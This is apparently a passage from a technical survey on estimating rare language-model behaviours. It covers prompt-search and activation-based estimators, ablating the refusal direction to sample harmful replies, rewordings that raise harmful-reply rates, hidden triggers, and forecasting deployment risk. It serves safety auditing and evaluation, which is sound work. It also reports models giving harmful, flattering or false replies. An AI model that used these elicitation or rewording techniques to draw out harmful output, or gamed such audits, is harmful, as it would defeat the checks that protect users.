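
### Rare inputs

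The same correction works when the prompt is random and the reply is fixed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any model in use. The prompts were random strings from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish tokens, with each token drawn independently. The behaviour was that a particular token had the highest logit after the prompt. They chose up to 256 such tokens for each model and distribution, with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion random prompts, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 prompts.

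Two of their methods search for prompts, using the wanted token's logit as the optimisation target. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the probability of each token at each position i:

q_i(t) ∝ p_i(t) · exp(s_i(t) / T),

where s_i(t) is the average gradient of the wanted logit for token t at that position, and T controls how strongly the score counts. With T = 1, a token that scores 2 more than another becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to it. The gradients depend on which prompts the method samples, so it alternates between sampling prompts and updating the scores.

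ITGIS misses effects that depend on combinations of tokens, such as a logit that rises only when two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) instead scores the whole prompt, using the distribution q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(logit(x) / T). It explores this distribution with a random walk that swaps one token at a time. Like GCG, it uses the gradient to propose swaps, but it sometimes accepts a worse prompt, so that in the long run it visits prompts in proportion to q.

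Their main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), does not need to find a prompt that works. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the last activation before the logits.
2. Rescale the activations so that every coordinate has a variance of 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in this rescaled space that gives the wanted token the highest logit. Its direction is d.
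4. Split every activation into a part a along d and a remainder b.
5. Combine each a with every b, and count the share of the n² combinations for which the wanted token comes first.

Suppose the token comes first only when a and b are both unusual, and each is unusual in one prompt out of 10,000. If a and b are independent, the true rate is one in 100 million, so 65,536 prompts will almost certainly contain no example. But they will contain about 6.6 unusual values of a and as many of b. Pairing every a with every b therefore gives about 43 successes out of 4.3 billion combinations, which is also one in 100 million. The program can count these successes without checking every combination, because the values of a that work for a given b form a single interval. It sorts the a's and, for each b, counts how many fall inside that interval.

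The gain disappears if the result depends on a alone, and the estimate is biased if a and b are related in a way that rescaling doesn't remove. Wu and Hilton found evidence of this bias when they ran QLD with many more samples. It improved, but levelled off at a worse result than input search.

Each estimate r̂ was scored against the true rate r using the loss r/r̂ − ln(r/r̂) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

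| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Input search did best at every model size. ITGIS did best on the smallest model and MHIS on the largest, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

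Wu and Hilton still favoured more work on estimates based on activations, because input search can't estimate a rate without finding an example. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular hash, but anyone can easily estimate that hash's probability by treating the output as random. A hidden trigger could pose a similar problem. They also point out that a developer could train a model to lower the estimated rate. With input search, this is ordinary adversarial training on the prompts found, while training against an activation-based estimate could reduce behaviours for which nobody has found a prompt.

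### A different ranking in 2026

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. An auditor can't do this without already knowing the rates they want to estimate. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without the adjustment. Input search often found no successful prompt for the rarest tokens and returned exactly zero.

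They also replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero:

B(r, r̂) = ∫ (t − r) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = r to t = r̂,

where ε is a tiny constant. They weight each result so that an error by a given factor costs about the same at any true rate. At α = 1.5, estimates ten times too high and ten times too low cost about the same. Larger values of α penalise underestimates more, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

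Their new estimator, gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), breaks one very rare event into a series of common ones. Let s be the wanted token's logit minus the highest other logit, so the token comes first when s reaches zero. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂, …, L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The method starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary prompts and sets the first threshold so that about 40% of them pass. It discards the rest and copies the survivors until there are 2,000 again. Then it moves each copy at random, rejecting any move that would take the copy below the threshold, and sets the next threshold. If 40% pass each time, about 20 rounds reach a rate of one in 100 million, since 0.4²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁸.

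To determine which moves are plausible, the method needs a formula for how activations are distributed. Parulekar and Liu used a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than a bell curve, and treated the rescaled coordinates as independent. The method therefore estimates how often the behaviour occurs under this fitted distribution, which may include activations that no prompt can produce.

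The table gives average losses, which are comparable only within a column.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

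With symmetric penalties, GA-AMLS did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, QLD did best on all three. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, so it incurs the heavier penalty less often. GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average, but its errors vary more from token to token and include some severe underestimates.

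QLD also beat both input searches on average, the opposite of the 2024 result. Parulekar and Liu had fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its estimates, but the size of the input-search losses suggests that the searches' estimates of zero contributed more to the reversal. At α = 2, estimating zero when the true rate is one in ten million gives a loss of about 300,000. In practice a zero is less harmful than this loss implies, because the auditor can see that the search failed, whereas a wrong estimate from activations looks the same as a correct one. When input search succeeds, it also provides actual prompts that produce the behaviour.

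GA-AMLS's lead over QLD is less certain than it appears in the table. Even 4.3 billion prompts contain only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event, so the "true" rates of the rarest tokens have a relative error of nearly 50%. After Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain tokens, GA-AMLS no longer led consistently under symmetric penalties. Its advantage was clearest for very rare tokens. On the four-layer model, it had a loss of 12 against QLD's 45 for tokens with 50 to 200 examples, but QLD did better on tokens with at least 2,000 examples, with a loss of 10 against GA-AMLS's 31.

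The method also took 300 to 400 times as long as QLD per token, and its accuracy depended on the assumed distribution. In a small test on hexadecimal prompts, it underestimated the probability of 8% of tokens by a factor of 1,000 or more when it assumed a Student-t distribution, and of 92% when it assumed a normal distribution. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models, natural prompts or behaviours longer than one token.

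### Rare outputs

Angell and colleagues estimated the other kind of rate, the probability that a language model gives a harmful reply to a fixed prompt. They began by having five models each generate 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful queries, the test already described for Llama-3.1-8B. A small judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and replies scoring at least 0.75 counted as harmful.

| Audited model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with a harmful reply in 10,000 samples |
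|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of queries, so the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B includes queries for which only one reply in 10,000 was judged harmful. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of queries even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge errs less often than this, at least on that model's refusals, but its error rate may be higher for other models, which word their refusals differently.

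Brute force took more than three million replies per model, so Angell and colleagues turned to importance sampling. They made the proposal by partly erasing the refusal direction u from the audited model's activations:

h̃ = h − λ(u·h)u, with λ between 0 and 1.

A larger λ gives more harmful replies, but they resemble the audited model's own replies less, and the weights become more uneven. Long replies are a problem because a reply's weight is the product of its per-token probability ratios. If the audited model gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the weight is 0.35 after 10 tokens and about 4 × 10⁻¹² after 250.

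They used two remedies. One mixes the two models at every token:

q_mix = (1 − α) · q_steered + α · p.

With α = 0.1, no single token can multiply the weight by more than 10. The other method switches from the steered model to the audited model after the first few tokens. From then on both probabilities are the same, so only the opening affects the weight. This suits refusals well because a model that has begun to comply often continues, although the earlier results with fixed openings show that it doesn't always.

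The steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point all need values. Angell and colleagues chose them by minimising

−(1/k) Σᵢ wᵢ · h(yᵢ) · log q(yᵢ),

where the samples yᵢ come from a mixture of many settings and h is 1 for a harmful reply. This favours the settings most likely to produce the harmful replies that the audited model itself would write. They used 10% of the queries to choose one setting for each model, then applied it to every query.

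The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples; 500 were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading but harmless questions. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

Brute force is an imperfect reference for the rarest cases. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%, and the comparison left out queries for which brute force produced no harmful replies. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4. That figure is too small to check by brute force, and such an estimate could be much too low if the proposal misses one form of the behaviour.

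The rate for one wording is also a poor guide to the rate for others. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each query. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the worst version. They checked the general pattern by drawing 100 ordinary samples for each of 100 queries. The share of queries with a harmful reply rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst version on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 5% to 31% on Phi-4. Some versions also softened the request, so not all of the change is due to wording.

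These estimates could also guide a search for prompts. The rate of harmful replies is the judged-response target J(x) with a yes/no judge. Importance sampling can distinguish a prompt with a rate of one in a million from one with a rate of one in 10,000, whereas direct sampling would usually score both as zero. Angell and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. Their method needs the model's weights, and they tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

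### Sampling without a proposal

Splitting can estimate the rate of rare replies without a steered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this. A program starts many replies from the unaltered model and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it uses a score or the model's activations to group the partial replies by how likely they seem to lead to the behaviour. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some in large ones, adjusting the replies' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

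Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look promising. If the program gives each group 50 places, each promising copy has a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004 and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196. Each promising copy that ends in the behaviour adds 0.0004 to the estimate. With ordinary sampling, the smallest estimate above zero would have been 0.01.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program groups the replies, although poor grouping makes it noisier. The estimate can still be badly off in a single run, because the 50 promising copies come from two openings and are far from independent. However, an auditor who changes the definition of the behaviour can reuse the same samples, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may miss the new behaviour. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on safety-related tasks, the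 method was more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling on both small and large models.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies splitting to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, raises a severity threshold in steps and multiplies the conditional probabilities, as GA-AMLS does with activations. It works on models that return only text and produces example prompts and replies at each severity level.

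### Forecasting deployment

A developer may know the rates for a thousand test queries but need to know the highest rate among a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the worst queries in the test. They convert each elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to the query shows the behaviour, into a score ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the share S of queries above a high score follows a straight line on a log scale:

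log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n then gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, the score that about one query in n should exceed.

For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 test queries have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 1 in 1,000 at least 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and on the fitted line it keeps falling by a third with every further factor of ten, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. This gives a forecast of about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

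Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the test, and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Most of the experiments used a token target, the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword, because it takes little compute to measure. This target can miss other wordings of the same information.

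Forecasts for the worst query were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

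Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a given probability were better, with average errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad reply when each query gets one:

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

As with model B, this can be high even if no single query is dangerous. Forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

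A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text, which is closer to the behaviour itself. The average error in the worst query's predicted probability was 0.17, both as a probability and in orders of magnitude. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query's probability would exceed one half.

The forecasts can also help an auditor plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. Choosing this way gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

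Angell and colleagues used their estimates of how often each query gets a harmful reply in place of the fixed sentence. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with a harmful-reply rate of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They used 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This check was probably easy, since the random split appears to have put versions of the same question on both sides. Unlike the fitted line, this formula also can't predict a rate higher than the highest among the test queries.

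Both methods assume that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude beyond their tests and did not study what happens when the kind of query changes. This assumption is a particular problem for triggers. If the test queries don't include the phrase that makes model A answer in German, the ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, and a line fitted to them contains no information about the phrase.

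The overall rate also depends on the mix of users, which *SCARCE* represents by η, the share who are adversarial. Suppose one user in 1,000 is adversarial, and adversarial users get a harmful reply 1% of the time, while everyone else gets one only one time in a million. The overall rate is about 11 in a million, of which adversarial users account for 10. If their share doubles, the rate rises to about 21 in a million, even though the model hasn't changed.
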